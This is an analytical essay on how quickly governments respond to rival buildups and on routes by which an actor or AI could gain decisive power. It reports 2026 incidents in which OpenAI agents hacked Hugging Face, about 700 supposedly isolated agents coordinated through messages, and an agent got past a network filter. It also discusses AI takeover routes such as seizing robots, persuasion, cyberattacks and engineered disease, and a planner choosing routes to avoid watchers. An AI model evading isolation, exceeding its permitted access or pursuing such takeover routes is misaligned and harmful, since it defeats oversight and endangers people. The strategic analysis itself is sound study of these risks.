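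Iran shows how long governments can take when no single deadline forces them to choose. An exile group revealed the Natanz plant in August 2002. Britain, France and Germany opened talks the following year and persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment for a time. The UN Security Council first imposed sanctions in December 2006, the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil in July 2012, and the agreement that limited enrichment came in July 2015. The United States left that agreement in 2018, seven years before the strikes of June 2025.

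The American part of those strikes took one night, but General Dan Caine, the top US military officer, said a specialist had started studying the Fordow plant in 2009 and had helped develop the bombs for it. A government that began preparing only after deciding to strike would need much longer than one night.

The 2020 pandemic tested how governments respond to something that grows exponentially. China reported a cluster of pneumonia cases on 31 December 2019, and the World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January. Britain ordered people to stay at home 53 days later, on 23 March, when infections were doubling every three or four days. The UK's public inquiry reported in 2025 that a lockdown one week earlier could have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave. Lockdown also came at a large economic cost, with the British economy shrinking by about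 a fifth in the second quarter of 2020.

Covid-19 vaccines were the quickest response that required making something new. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Britain approved a vaccine that December. Researchers had worked for years on related viruses and on the technology behind the vaccine, and governments paid companies to prepare production before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Similar preparation could shorten a response to a buildup, but governments would have to accept paying for some factories they turn out not to need.

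### Artillery shells after 2022

Weapons take time to produce after governments order them. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States made about 14,000 standard 155-millimetre artillery shells a month. The army planned to reach 100,000 a month by October 2025. By the middle of that year, more than three years after the invasion, it was making about 40,000.

Europe was also slow to start. In March 2023, 13 months after the invasion, the European Union promised Ukraine a million shells within a year. It delivered about half of them by the deadline and the rest by late 2024. The German company Rheinmetall built a large new ammunition plant in about 18 months, but when the plant opened in August 2025, it still had years of expansion ahead.

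Factories also lacked explosives and propellant. The United States had stopped making TNT in the 1980s and signed a contract for a new plant only in November 2024. Manufacturers were reluctant to expand without long-term contracts because they expected orders to collapse once the war ended. Western governments could all see the war and agreed that Ukraine needed shells, so these delays had little to do with recognising the threat.

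| Case | Decision time | Action time |
|---|---|---|
| Cuba, 1962 | 5 days | 7 days, until the Soviet Union agreed to withdraw |
| British lockdown, 2020 | 53 days | 16 days, until daily deaths peaked |
| Israel and Syria's reactor, 2007 | About 6 months | One night |
| European shells for Ukraine | 13 months | About 20 months |
| British rearmament | 28 months | 18 months, until the first modern fighters |
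| Iran's enrichment programme | 4 years and 4 months, until the first UN sanctions | 8 years and 7 months, until the 2015 agreement |

In the 36-month example, outsiders believe their evidence in month 18. If they then responded as quickly as Israel did in 2007, they would finish in month 24, a year before the builder. If they took as long as the European Union did to supply its shells, they would finish in month 51, 15 months too late.

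The quick responses stopped or destroyed something, while the slow ones required manufacturing shells or fighters. A watcher that plans to answer a buildup with one of its own would therefore probably be slow. Its best chance of a fast response is to attack a few essential sites, but a robot industry spread over thousands of plants may not have any. Delay also matters more if the rival's industry is growing. An industry that doubled every year would grow 16-fold in the four years between the British committee's report and the first Hurricanes.

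### Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026

AI systems can do harm in less time than any of these governments took to respond. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report (August 2026), the company found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, and moved to contain them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

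The attack had ended a week before the company that ran the agents knew it was responsible. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused some of its training for two weeks. A US senator opened an investigation in September, about eight weeks after the attack.

OpenAI reacted faster the next time. According to a Press Trust of India report that month, on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and by 25 September had said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, along with any testing or use that gave them tools. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites.

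OpenAI could act within days because it owned the computers and needed nobody's permission to switch them off. A foreign government would have learned of the July attack from Hugging Face's announcement and could only have asked OpenAI to stop or tried to force it to.

### What a watcher can do

A government that sees a rival's buildup has six main options, which it can combine.

| Response | Delay in past cases | Main risk |
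|---|---|---|
| Negotiate | 20 months from interim to final agreement with Iran | The builder keeps working while it talks |
| Impose sanctions | Four years to the first UN sanctions on Iran, ten to the European oil embargo | A builder with its own suppliers hardly notices |
| Sabotage | Probably years to prepare, for the Stuxnet computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges | The builder repairs the damage and improves its defences |
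| Strike | Six months for Syria's reactor, nearly 23 years for Iran's plants | Retaliation, possibly nuclear |
| Catch up | Four years for the first Soviet bomb | The leader keeps moving, and other countries see a second buildup |
| Form a coalition | 13 months for the European Union to agree on shells | The most reluctant member sets the pace |

The options also interfere with each other. Sanctions can push a builder to develop its own suppliers, which makes later sanctions weaker, and a strike can end inspections, as happened in Iran. A strike is the fastest option, but it is much more dangerous against a rival with nuclear weapons. Israel could bomb Syria without risking its own destruction, but neither the United States nor China could assume the same if it struck the other.

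### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Under Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's deterrence proposal, states would first covertly sabotage a threatening AI project. If that failed, they would escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and broader hostilities. They would also discuss thresholds, allow some inspection and keep data centres away from cities so that attacks would kill fewer people.

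Despite its name, the proposal differs from nuclear deterrence, which threatens to punish an attack after it happens. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They present it as a way to hold off dangerous projects for some years while states build a more verifiable system. Their main example of a threshold is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AIs designs the next generation of AI without human help.

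The first objection is that rivals may not see such a project in time. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress, because a new algorithm can matter as much as a new building. His example is DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised American officials and AI developers in January 2025 and had needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors. A country stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service could also provoke an attack by mistake. Spying to avoid that mistake might look like theft of the technology, and would raise tensions further. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also casts doubt on whether great powers would recognise the critical threshold before superintelligence arrived.

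Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal, and that inspections would improve visibility. They add that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence. On that timeline, a government that has already prepared its sabotage would have time to act, but in half of the cases in the table the decision alone took more than a year.

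The second problem is that the thresholds are vague. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear explosion is an obvious event, whereas AI research becomes automated gradually. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, warns that a state could take many small steps, none of which would justify an attack. A model built to be a better programmer also becomes a better AI researcher, and developers often can't predict how good it will be. MIRI also finds a circularity in the MAIM proposal. States need inspections to tell whether a rival has crossed the line, but they would obtain those inspections by threatening to respond when it does.

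Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague threat can still work. No state has shut down the American power grid with a cyberattack, even though nobody knows exactly what would trigger a military response. A state could also use early, limited sabotage to signal to a rival that it had gone too far. But the rival would have to know that the sabotage was deliberate and why it was done. If it mistook the sabotage for a software fault, it would learn nothing about the limit.

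MIRI's third criticism is that sabotage delays a project without stopping it. Developers can restart an interrupted training run from a saved copy, and MIRI estimates that Stuxnet damaged about 11 percent of the vulnerable centrifuges. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI's author had seen, the two sides sabotaged each other but never halted AI development. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger thezvi isn't sure what a few months of delay would be worth. He also notes that North Korea bet correctly that nobody would go far enough to stop it from getting nuclear weapons.

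A rough calculation supports the worry about delay. Suppose a country's AI computing capacity triples every year and an attack destroys 90 percent of it. If the chip factories survive and deliveries continue as planned, the country regains its old capacity in about seven months. A single project could recover faster if the country concentrated its resources there. If the project had used a fifth of the country's computers before the attack, and then received all the surviving computers and all new deliveries, it would be back to its old capacity in about a month. An attacker could gain more time by destroying the chip factories, but the most important ones are in Taiwan and supply much of the world.

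Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money on protecting its data centres, which would leave less for research, and a state that carried on despite repeated warnings would reveal its intentions. These effects help if other governments can use the time gained. In the 36-month example, a six-month setback would raise the margin from three months to nine, which is enough for another response on Israel's timetable but not for producing shells.

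MIRI would prefer to draw the line earlier, at advanced chip production or large concentrations of computing power, which are easier to monitor. States would then have to act on weaker evidence of danger and give up some of the benefits of AI. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue for a verified agreement not to race at all. The usual argument for racing is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They reason that such an advantage would also give rivals grounds to attack the project before it finished, which is an argument against racing. They expect such a project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, which would help inspectors. That seems optimistic, because satellite images show little about what a data centre's chips are computing.

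Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, estimates the probability of the whole sequence, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he gives a 60 percent chance that China will delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The product is about 25 percent. The inputs are personal judgments and, as with the five premises, the combined probability is much lower than any one of them.

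### What officials did in RAND's exercises

RAND has tested how people might respond to an AI crisis by having them play senior US officials in an invented one. According to Girven, its researchers have run 52 of these two-hour exercises across nine scenarios.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise in which participants learned that China had started a $200 billion programme to achieve artificial general intelligence within 12 months. An American company then claimed to have already achieved it and asked for government support. Participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had. Those who expected whoever came first to gain a lasting advantage wanted more aggressive action, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Others, who worried more about safety, were willing to give up some of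 the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes another scenario, which started with a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems that killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Participants did not know who was behind it. They wanted to confront China if China was responsible, but to work closely with China if the attacker was an AI system out of human control, and they could not do both. A week later in the story, they learned that the attackers were AI agents, which had begun taking over factories. Participants thought an effective response might by then be almost impossible. They wanted to shut down the affected machines but doubted that the government had a plan or the means to do so, and many of the machines might have come from foreign manufacturers.

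These exercises can't measure how long a real government would take, because participants had to reach a recommendation within two hours. In the four runs of the cyberattack scenario, current or former government officials filled only 17 of the 50 places, and analysts filled the rest. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises with more senior players. In each of Germany, the Netherlands and France, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members facing criminals who had used a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks.

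Participants in the Los Angeles scenario identified some measures that made sense whoever was responsible. Governments could strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They could do most of this before a crisis, without first agreeing on which rival posed the threat.

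## Routes to decisive power that need little industry

The argument's fifth premise is that the leader cannot gain decisive capability without a visible industrial buildup. If that is false, a government could watch factories, purchases and prices perfectly and still get no warning. A small-footprint route, one that needs little visible industry, would disprove the premise only if it worked against every serious rival, because rivals that were merely hurt could still respond.

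*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* lists eight possible pathways: a counterforce strike, drone swarms, chemical and biological weapons, industrial capture, social engineering, cyberweapons, nanotechnology and "unknown unknowns". For each, Pimpale suggests asking what materials the builder must first obtain and how long the breakout would take. A counterforce strike would need a lot of industry, with thousands of interceptors and two to five years of work. The table answers the same questions for six routes that seem to need much less. Its entries are rough estimates because nobody has measured most of these quantities.

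| Route | Materials and plant | Breakout time | Signature beforehand | What it gives | Main defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Computers | Hours to months | Almost none outside the network | Disruption, some temporary control | Isolated networks, backups |
| Engineered disease | A laboratory | Months to years | Very little | Destruction | Clean air, masks, vaccines |
| Persuasion and political capture | Computers, access to people | Months to years | Ordinary politics | Control | Independent advice, divided powers |
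| Taking over others' forces or robots | Whatever others have built | Minutes to days | Ordinary industry | Control, while the machines run | Varied software, manual shut-off |
| Drones placed in advance | A workshop and vehicles | 18 months in one case | A few odd purchases | Destruction of exposed targets | Shelters, dispersal |
| Molecular manufacturing | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Possibly control | Unknown |

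Pimpale thinks people can identify most of the dangerous technologies in advance, because an early superintelligence would probably reach known ideas before unknown ones. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, about 30 years before anyone built one, although he did not know the exact mechanism. If Pimpale is right, governments can prepare defences against those technologies before anyone builds them.

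### Smaller plants and cheaper computing

Weapons programmes have tended to shrink as engineers learned more. Uranium enrichment, for example, shrank when centrifuges replaced gaseous diffusion. Computing is following the same pattern. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every 8 months since 2012, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Combined with the 1.6-fold yearly gain in computing per watt, this trend would cut the electricity needed for a fixed capability by a factor of about 4.5 a year. The table starts from the earlier example of 100,000 H100 chips, whose servers draw 128 MW.

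| Years later | Power for the same capability, halving every 8 months | Halving every 14 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 128 MW | 128 MW |
| 1 | 28 MW | 44 MW |
| 2 | 6 MW | 15 MW |
| 3 | 1.4 MW | 5 MW |

Within two or three years, the site would draw less than about 10 MW, the level at which computing sites begin to stand out in satellite images. A government that relied on finding large data centres would then have no good way to tell who had the capability.

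But the small site would only have what the best laboratories had two or three years earlier. If those laboratories published their results, defenders would have had that time to find and fix the weaknesses such a model could exploit. The delay would not help if the first developer kept the capability secret or nobody used the time. The calculation also covers only training, and a project running millions of copies of its model would still need a lot of computers.

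### Cyber operations

Preparations for a cyberattack take place inside other people's networks, so satellites and customs records don't reveal them. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was over before OpenAI knew its agents had carried it out.

It is less clear how much power a cyberattack can give. An AI that took over several hundred of the roughly 15,800 satellites now operating could interfere with the navigation and time signals that airlines, phone networks and stock exchanges use. Losing GPS would cost the United States about $1 billion a day. But most infrastructure that depends on satellites has backups that could take over within hours to weeks, and satellites carry less than 5 percent of the world's communications. The attacker could cause chaos and perhaps extort concessions, but it would struggle to govern people.

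Nuclear command systems are a more dangerous target. Two guests on Luisa Rodriguez's podcast think cyberattacks may be the most plausible way to stop a government from ordering retaliation. Even commanders in a bunker 700 metres underground need digital networks to reach their weapons. But nobody can rehearse such an attack on the real target, so an attacker could hardly be certain it would work.

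### Engineered disease and the Soviet programme

The Soviet Union created Biopreparat, an agency that looked like a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise, in April 1974, two years after signing the treaty banning biological weapons. It employed 30,000 to 40,000 people and included five large research institutes with a military focus, three pilot plants and five factories that could make both civilian and military products.

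The West learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme mainly from defectors. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. The Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly said it suspected a weapons accident, but it had no proof. In 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain and described a programme ten times larger than Western governments had suspected. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's first deputy director, defected in 1992 and confirmed Pasechnik's account.

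The first strong public clue came after five years, and a reliable estimate of the size took about fifteen, far longer than the median lag for the ten nuclear projects. An enrichment hall's only civilian use is making reactor fuel, but a fermentation plant can make vaccines or animal feed, and it looks the same from above whatever it makes.

Biopreparat also suggests that big secrets don't always leak. If only 1,000 of its employees understood its purpose, one defection in 15 years implies that each had roughly a one in 15,000 chance of exposing it in a given year, compared with the one in 1,000 assumed in the earlier calculation. A single case can't establish the true rate, and it was unusually hard for Soviet citizens to leave the country.

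Biopreparat needed so many people partly because it was preparing for a large war. A contagious disease spreads by itself, so a project that relied on one could be much smaller. Observers might have almost nothing to detect until people fell ill.

Disease is a poor instrument of rule, however, because it would infect the attacker's own people along with everyone else. Pimpale gives the example of a weapon that kills 99 percent of humanity and spares a few immune people. He thinks a terrorist group might accept that outcome but a democracy never would, so whether the weapon is decisive could depend on who owns it. An AI that did not care about people might accept it too, since diseases do not infect computers.

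Even without knowing which disease is coming, defenders can filter indoor air, stockpile masks, test sewage for unfamiliar pathogens and require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their orders. Developing vaccines took most of a year even at the record pace of 2020, so a government that relied on them alone would probably respond too late to a fast-spreading disease.

### Persuasion and political capture

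Persuasion could be enough to gain control of a state with its army, factories and nuclear weapons intact. Adolf Hitler became German chancellor on 30 January 1933, and 52 days later parliament gave him the power to make laws without its consent. He had built nothing that aerial photographs could have revealed. His party's growth was public, but the conservative politicians who helped him into office expected to control him.

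An AI could try to influence a few hundred officials in private conversations that leave no public trace. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay about AI and nuclear deterrence, describes a gradual version of this. A country with a large technological lead demands one small concession at a time, while propaganda convinces its rival's elite that resistance is hopeless. No single demand seems worth a nuclear war. This is still dangerous for the stronger side, because nobody can predict which demand will be one too many. That depends on a leader's pride, domestic politics and fear of losing power.

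According to the essay, superhuman persuasion is likely to work very well on an unaided person, but less well on someone whose own AI checks the arguments. This defence fails if that AI runs on the persuader's model. It also does little to protect officials who gain money or votes by agreeing.

Political capture could happen through a treaty rather than an attack. Pimpale imagines one that puts advanced AI under a single international project and punishes countries that break the rules. The project's leaders would together have a decisive strategic advantage without a war. The treaty would be public, and many people might welcome it, so the important question for outsiders would be who controlled the project.

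### Taking over machines that others built

An attacker can also seize weapons and factories that others have built. Germany took the Czech lands in March 1939 without a battle, gaining a large army's equipment and some of Europe's best arms factories. Czech-built tanks equipped three of the ten armoured divisions that attacked France the next year. Observers who counted only tanks from German factories would have missed them.

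Robots could make this much faster, because whoever controls their software controls the machines. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this kind of takeover, but few robots suited to it exist today. Most of the 5 million industrial robots are arms fixed to a factory floor, and the largest count of humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 was about 40,000.

Taking control of robots already in use would become a route to decisive power as the robot economy grew. If the world had 100 million mobile robots and five developers supplied the software for equal shares, an AI that controlled one developer's robots would have 20 million of them, about as many as there are soldiers on active duty worldwide today. Outsiders would have seen every factory that made the robots, but ordinary companies would have built them for ordinary customers, so nothing outsiders saw would have implicated anyone.

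Robots still need electricity. With the 2 kilowatt-hour battery and 300-watt power use assumed earlier, a humanoid would run for less than seven hours. Defenders who kept control of the power grid could wait out an uprising, though they would suffer some harm in the meantime. They could also require a physical off switch on every machine. The earlier proposal to limit how much any one developer's AI may control would help defenders keep control of the grid.

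### The June 2025 drone strikes

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, launched 117 small drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases, in an attack it called Spiderweb. One of the bases was in Siberia, 4,300 kilometres from Ukraine. The work took a year, six months and nine days. It began in November 2023, according to the service's chief, Vasyl Maliuk (Stars and Stripes, 2025).

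Russia had chances to notice. Customs officers held up some of the cargo because it included banned goods, and the Ukrainians bribed them. But each participant knew only one part of the plan. People who built the drones did not know what they were for, and the truck drivers seem to have thought they were delivering wooden cabins. In September 2026 a Moscow court released the four surviving drivers for lack of evidence.

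Counts of the damage differ widely, even though anyone could buy satellite images of the bases. The Security Service of Ukraine's own page, *June 1, 2025*, lists 41 aircraft as destroyed, but Ukrainian officials had earlier claimed 41 hit and 12 destroyed.

| Who counted | Aircraft |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian officials, June 2025 | 41 hit, 12 of them destroyed |
| Janes, a defence analysis company | At least 22 heavily damaged or destroyed |
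| Two US officials | About 20 hit, 10 of them destroyed |
| The Washington Post, from satellite images | At least 12 damaged |

Ukraine used a few truckloads of cheap drones to destroy or damage about 20 percent of Russia's operational long-range aircraft, according to a Financial Times estimate cited in *Ukraine’s Drone Attack on Russia’s Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications* (Starchak, 2025). Russia builds one strategic bomber a year, so Starchak expects replacing the losses to take at least seven years.

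Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb did not disarm Russia. Missile Matters' *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?* estimates that Russia lost about 18 percent of its strategic bombers, and that bombers would deliver about 11 percent of its strategic warheads. Together, these figures imply that Russia lost about 2 percent of its ability to deliver those warheads. PISM, a Polish foreign-policy institute, pointed out that Russia relies mainly on submarines and land-based missiles for retaliation. Meduza's *The impact of 'Spiderweb'* (2025) judged the operation unlikely to have any real effect on the course of the war. Russian air attacks on Ukraine increased in June 2025, the month of the operation.

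Others find the strikes more alarming. *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*, an essay published by Stanford University, opens with them and warns of a coming crisis in strategic stability. Starchak thinks similar attacks could follow on submarines in port and on missile launchers, whose positions are also known. Missile Matters also describes the loss of even one submarine in dock as a potentially major blow to Russia's deterrent.

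Russia could have defended the bombers cheaply. Its military leaders had talked about shelters since 2022, but a few days before the attack the defence minister was still looking at a model of one. The design was a half-open fabric hangar, which Starchak thinks would not have stopped the drones. The aircraft also stood close together, because only four airfields were suitable as permanent bases.

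Good intelligence can defeat such a plan quickly. In 2026 the United States flew a dozen B-1 bombers out of RAF Fairford in England after officials received intelligence about a suspected Iranian drone plot, and British police arrested five men in nearby woods. Hindustan Times' *Suspected Iranian Drone Plot Raises Security Questions at U.K. Bases* says it is unclear whether Iran could have carried out the attack. British law still stopped soldiers from bringing down drones outside the base, because only police and prison officers may do that in a public place. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?* argues that changes to legal powers, training and organisation matter as much as new equipment.

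### Molecular manufacturing

Molecular manufacturing, an idea the engineer Eric Drexler popularised in 1986, would use tiny machines to assemble products molecule by molecule. If the machines could also copy themselves, one gram of them that doubled every day would weigh about a tonne after 20 days and about a million tonnes after 40. A builder could start in a single room, and outsiders might have only a few weeks between the first visible sign and the end of the buildup.

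Nobody knows whether the self-copying molecular machines that Drexler proposed are possible. The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued in a debate with him that no mechanical hand could place atoms as precisely as they would require. Living cells show that molecular machines can copy themselves, but cells work in water, need particular nutrients and usually take hours or days to divide. Any version would need raw materials and energy and would give off heat, so it could stay hidden only while it was small.

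Pimpale treats nanotechnology as a breakthrough that might otherwise be decades or centuries away. He thinks an AI could develop nanotechnology far ahead of rivals only by going from human level to strong superintelligence within hours or weeks. He expects systems like today's to take months or years, which would probably leave several projects close together.

### Why a superior planner might choose one of these routes

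A planner much more intelligent than its rivals would know what they were watching, because governments and researchers publish most of their methods. If it could win either by building a thousand factories or by quieter means, it would have good reason to choose the quieter means. The better governments became at spotting robot factories, the more a planner would gain by avoiding them, just as inspections of declared nuclear plants give a state seeking a bomb a reason to avoid using those plants.

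Ukraine faced a similar choice. It had no bombers that could reach Siberia, and Russia would have noticed an attempt to build some.

The planner also needs only one route to work, so defenders have to close all of them. If each of the six routes had a 10 percent chance of success and the chances were independent, at least one would succeed 47 percent of the time. The chances probably aren't independent, since one obstacle, such as a rival's nuclear submarines, could defeat several routes, and that would lower the figure. But the figure leaves out any route that only the planner has thought of.

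An AI might accept risks that no government would. A commenter on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that it could tolerate losing 99 percent of its own side in a war, because the surviving copies could restore the rest. The essay's author agrees that such an AI would need a much smaller lead to make an attack worthwhile.

### What a small attack leaves undone

A country with nuclear weapons can punish an attacker even after terrible losses. Pimpale argues that an attacker must ensure that the victim's leaders cannot or will not retaliate, that their weapons do not survive, or that it can tolerate the retaliation. Tools that need little industry help with the first and sometimes with the second. Intercepting missiles takes substantial industry. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that reliably stopping one North Korean missile from space would take more than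 1,600 interceptors.

A first strike that only partly succeeds is not enough, as Rodriguez's guests stress. Russia deploys at least 1,600 strategic warheads, so a strike that destroyed 95 percent of them would leave at least 80. Few governments would accept that risk for an advantage they might gain more slowly by other means.

But retaliation requires a known attacker. Starchak asks how a nuclear power would identify the organiser of a drone attack that nobody claimed. An engineered disease could be harder still to trace, and an AI running on computers in twenty countries would have no capital to threaten. Nuclear weapons protect a country much better from another state than from an AI that no state controls.

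Destruction alone also would not give an attacker control over its rivals. Under Pimpale's definition, the winner has to keep every rival from developing stronger technology, so it would have to attack again each time one rebuilt. By the earlier estimate, a country that lost most of its AI computers could recover within months. Repeated attacks would give the victims evidence of who was responsible and time to prepare.

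The winner would still need industry afterwards. Computers need replacing, and power stations need fuel and repairs. An AI that killed the people who did this work before robots could replace them would soon lose its electricity. It would have to keep many people alive and working for it, or wait until machines could run mines, power plants and chip factories without them.

If the attacker waited, there would be a visible buildup, but other people would do it, openly and for profit. Once it was complete, the attacker could attack the human population with a weapon that needs little industry, then take over what people had built. The most useful warning sign would then be how much of the power and chip supply could run for a year without human workers. Governments could measure that with surveys and trial shutdowns, without anyone having to admit to hostile plans.

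Routes that need little industry can also help an ordinary buildup, even if they don't give the leader decisive power on their own. In the 36-month example, persuasion or a cyberattack that delayed outsiders by six months would make their response three months late instead of three months early.

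## How much of a lead survives

A country that is ahead in AI can lose its lead in three ways while it builds factories. Rivals can improve their own AI. They can learn from the leader's products, employees and published research, or steal its secrets through spying. They can also respond physically, by sabotaging the buildup, attacking it or starting one of their own. Only the physical response depends on noticing the buildup, so the lead can shrink even if rivals never see the factories.

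### How far ahead the leaders are

Across dozens of tests, the best Chinese models now score as well as American models did about six and a half months ago, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Most Chinese companies let anyone download their best models, and the leading American companies don't, so this lag is also a rough measure of the gap between open and closed models.

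How far Chinese models trail American ones depends on the test. In March 2026 the best Chinese model was only 2.7 percent behind the best American one on Arena, which ranks models by which answers people prefer. But in a joint US and British assessment, Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July, was well behind the newest American models at hacking (Heffernan 2026, *United States vs China*).

Leads between American companies seem to be shorter. In October 2026 Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which took first place on a new benchmark index two weeks after Google had announced a model that was not quite at the frontier. Zvi notes in *AI #192* that nobody outside Google could use Carbon yet. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads a small research group called the AI Futures Project, asked an audience of about 100 people, some 40 percent of whom worked at leading AI companies,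 how far ahead a company would be when it had fully automated its own AI research. The typical answer was three months, and they expected the company to give up only a third of that for safety (Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026)). A show of hands is weak evidence, but the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* also takes the view that the winner of the race will not have much of a lead.

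All of these figures describe models known outside the company. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* considers what might happen when China has a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, which had alarmed security officials. One possibility is that the model stays inside laboratories and ministries, and outsiders hear only rumours. The measured gap would then be larger than the real one, and outsiders would not know by how much.

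### How know-how leaks

The United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calculated that this should give the United States a lead of about 13 months. The actual lead is shorter, which the institute attributes to distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one. It estimates that Chinese companies recover about half the gap this way. China's embassy has called such accusations against Moonshot, the company behind Kimi K3, entirely unfounded.

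The calculation is sensitive to the ratio of computing power. If 16 times the computing power is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three months. But according to a United Nations report from July 2026, cited in Mint's *Behind the Nvidia affair sits a vast Chinese spying machine*, the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 percent. That ratio of five to one would be worth about seven and a half months, leaving little to attribute to distillation. The two ratios measure different things, and Chinese companies may also use chips in other countries, so the effect of distillation could be anywhere from small to very large.

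If the Institute is right, American companies could roughly double their lead by refusing to sell access to their best models. But they would lose the revenue that pays for the next models and give rivals a stronger reason to steal. Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission that because Mythos was not available to try, China would have to steal it to learn what it could do. He said algorithms, chips and the unwritten knowledge of how to train a model were also worth taking.

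Leaks through staff are harder to prevent. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* calls people the leakiest part of any secure project. Their conversations can leak too. In October 2026, security testers exploited weaknesses in other companies' software to get into the Slack workspace used by Anthropic's employees.

Much know-how has spread without theft. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on it. A leader could stop publishing, but Chinese companies that release their models would still give everyone else a starting point about half a year old.

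AI could close some of these leaks by leaving fewer people for spies to recruit. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, nevertheless argues that human spies will become more important, because AI will make technical spying cheap and flood the world with false information. Both could be true, since governments may want human sources more even as fewer people know anything useful.

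### When AI speeds up research

Today's leads are measured while people still do most of the research. If a company automated its research, it might make progress ten times faster from that day. A rival six and a half months behind, still working at the old speed, would take that long to reach the point where the leader automated. By then, the leader would have made 65 months of progress at the old speed. The gap on the calendar would be the same, but the rival would have more than five years of work to catch up on.

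Nobody knows whether research will speed up that much. Fist, Khan and colleagues find evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, but think it is less clear how much this would speed up AI progress itself. Experiments need computers, so a leader that already uses all of its computers can't run ten times as many experiments just because it has more researchers.

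### Kokotajlo and Davidson on outgrowing the world

Tom Davidson asked in a LessWrong post whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, and debated it with Kokotajlo in the comments. Kokotajlo thinks that even China, or maybe Israel, could do it from a six-month lead if AI improves as fast as in his earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, and nobody goes to war or imposes a trade embargo. He reasons that if a country makes progress at 100 times normal speed, a six-month lead amounts to 50 years of military progress. He suggests that a lead of 20 years, or perhaps 40, would have let a country like Israel beat one like the United States at any time in the past century.

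His conclusion depends on the speed of progress as much as on the length of the lead. A six-month lead equals 20 years at the normal pace only if progress is 40 times faster, and the three-month lead that Kokotajlo's audience expected would require progress to be 80 times faster. Weapons also have to be tested and manufactured. If AI made research 100 times faster but testing and production only five times faster, and the latter two were the bottleneck, a six-month lead would equal two and a half years.

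Davidson's main objection was that copying would speed up too. An engineer who takes apart a foreign robot starts with more clues than the engineer who invented it, so Davidson saw no reason for copying to speed up less than invention. He also expected the leading company to sell its technology abroad, because its AI would be worth most when combined with other countries' workers and machines, and foreign governments could tax the results.

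Kokotajlo agreed that copying would keep pace if every country had similar AI, but he was imagining that only one did. He argued that German engineers without superintelligence would need months or years to understand an American product, and by then it would be obsolete. Davidson accepted much of this. He estimated that in a takeoff like the one in *AI 2027*, a six-month lead might be equivalent to having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times faster and much more cleverly. He thought Germany might well be too slow in that case, even with help from Chinese AI.

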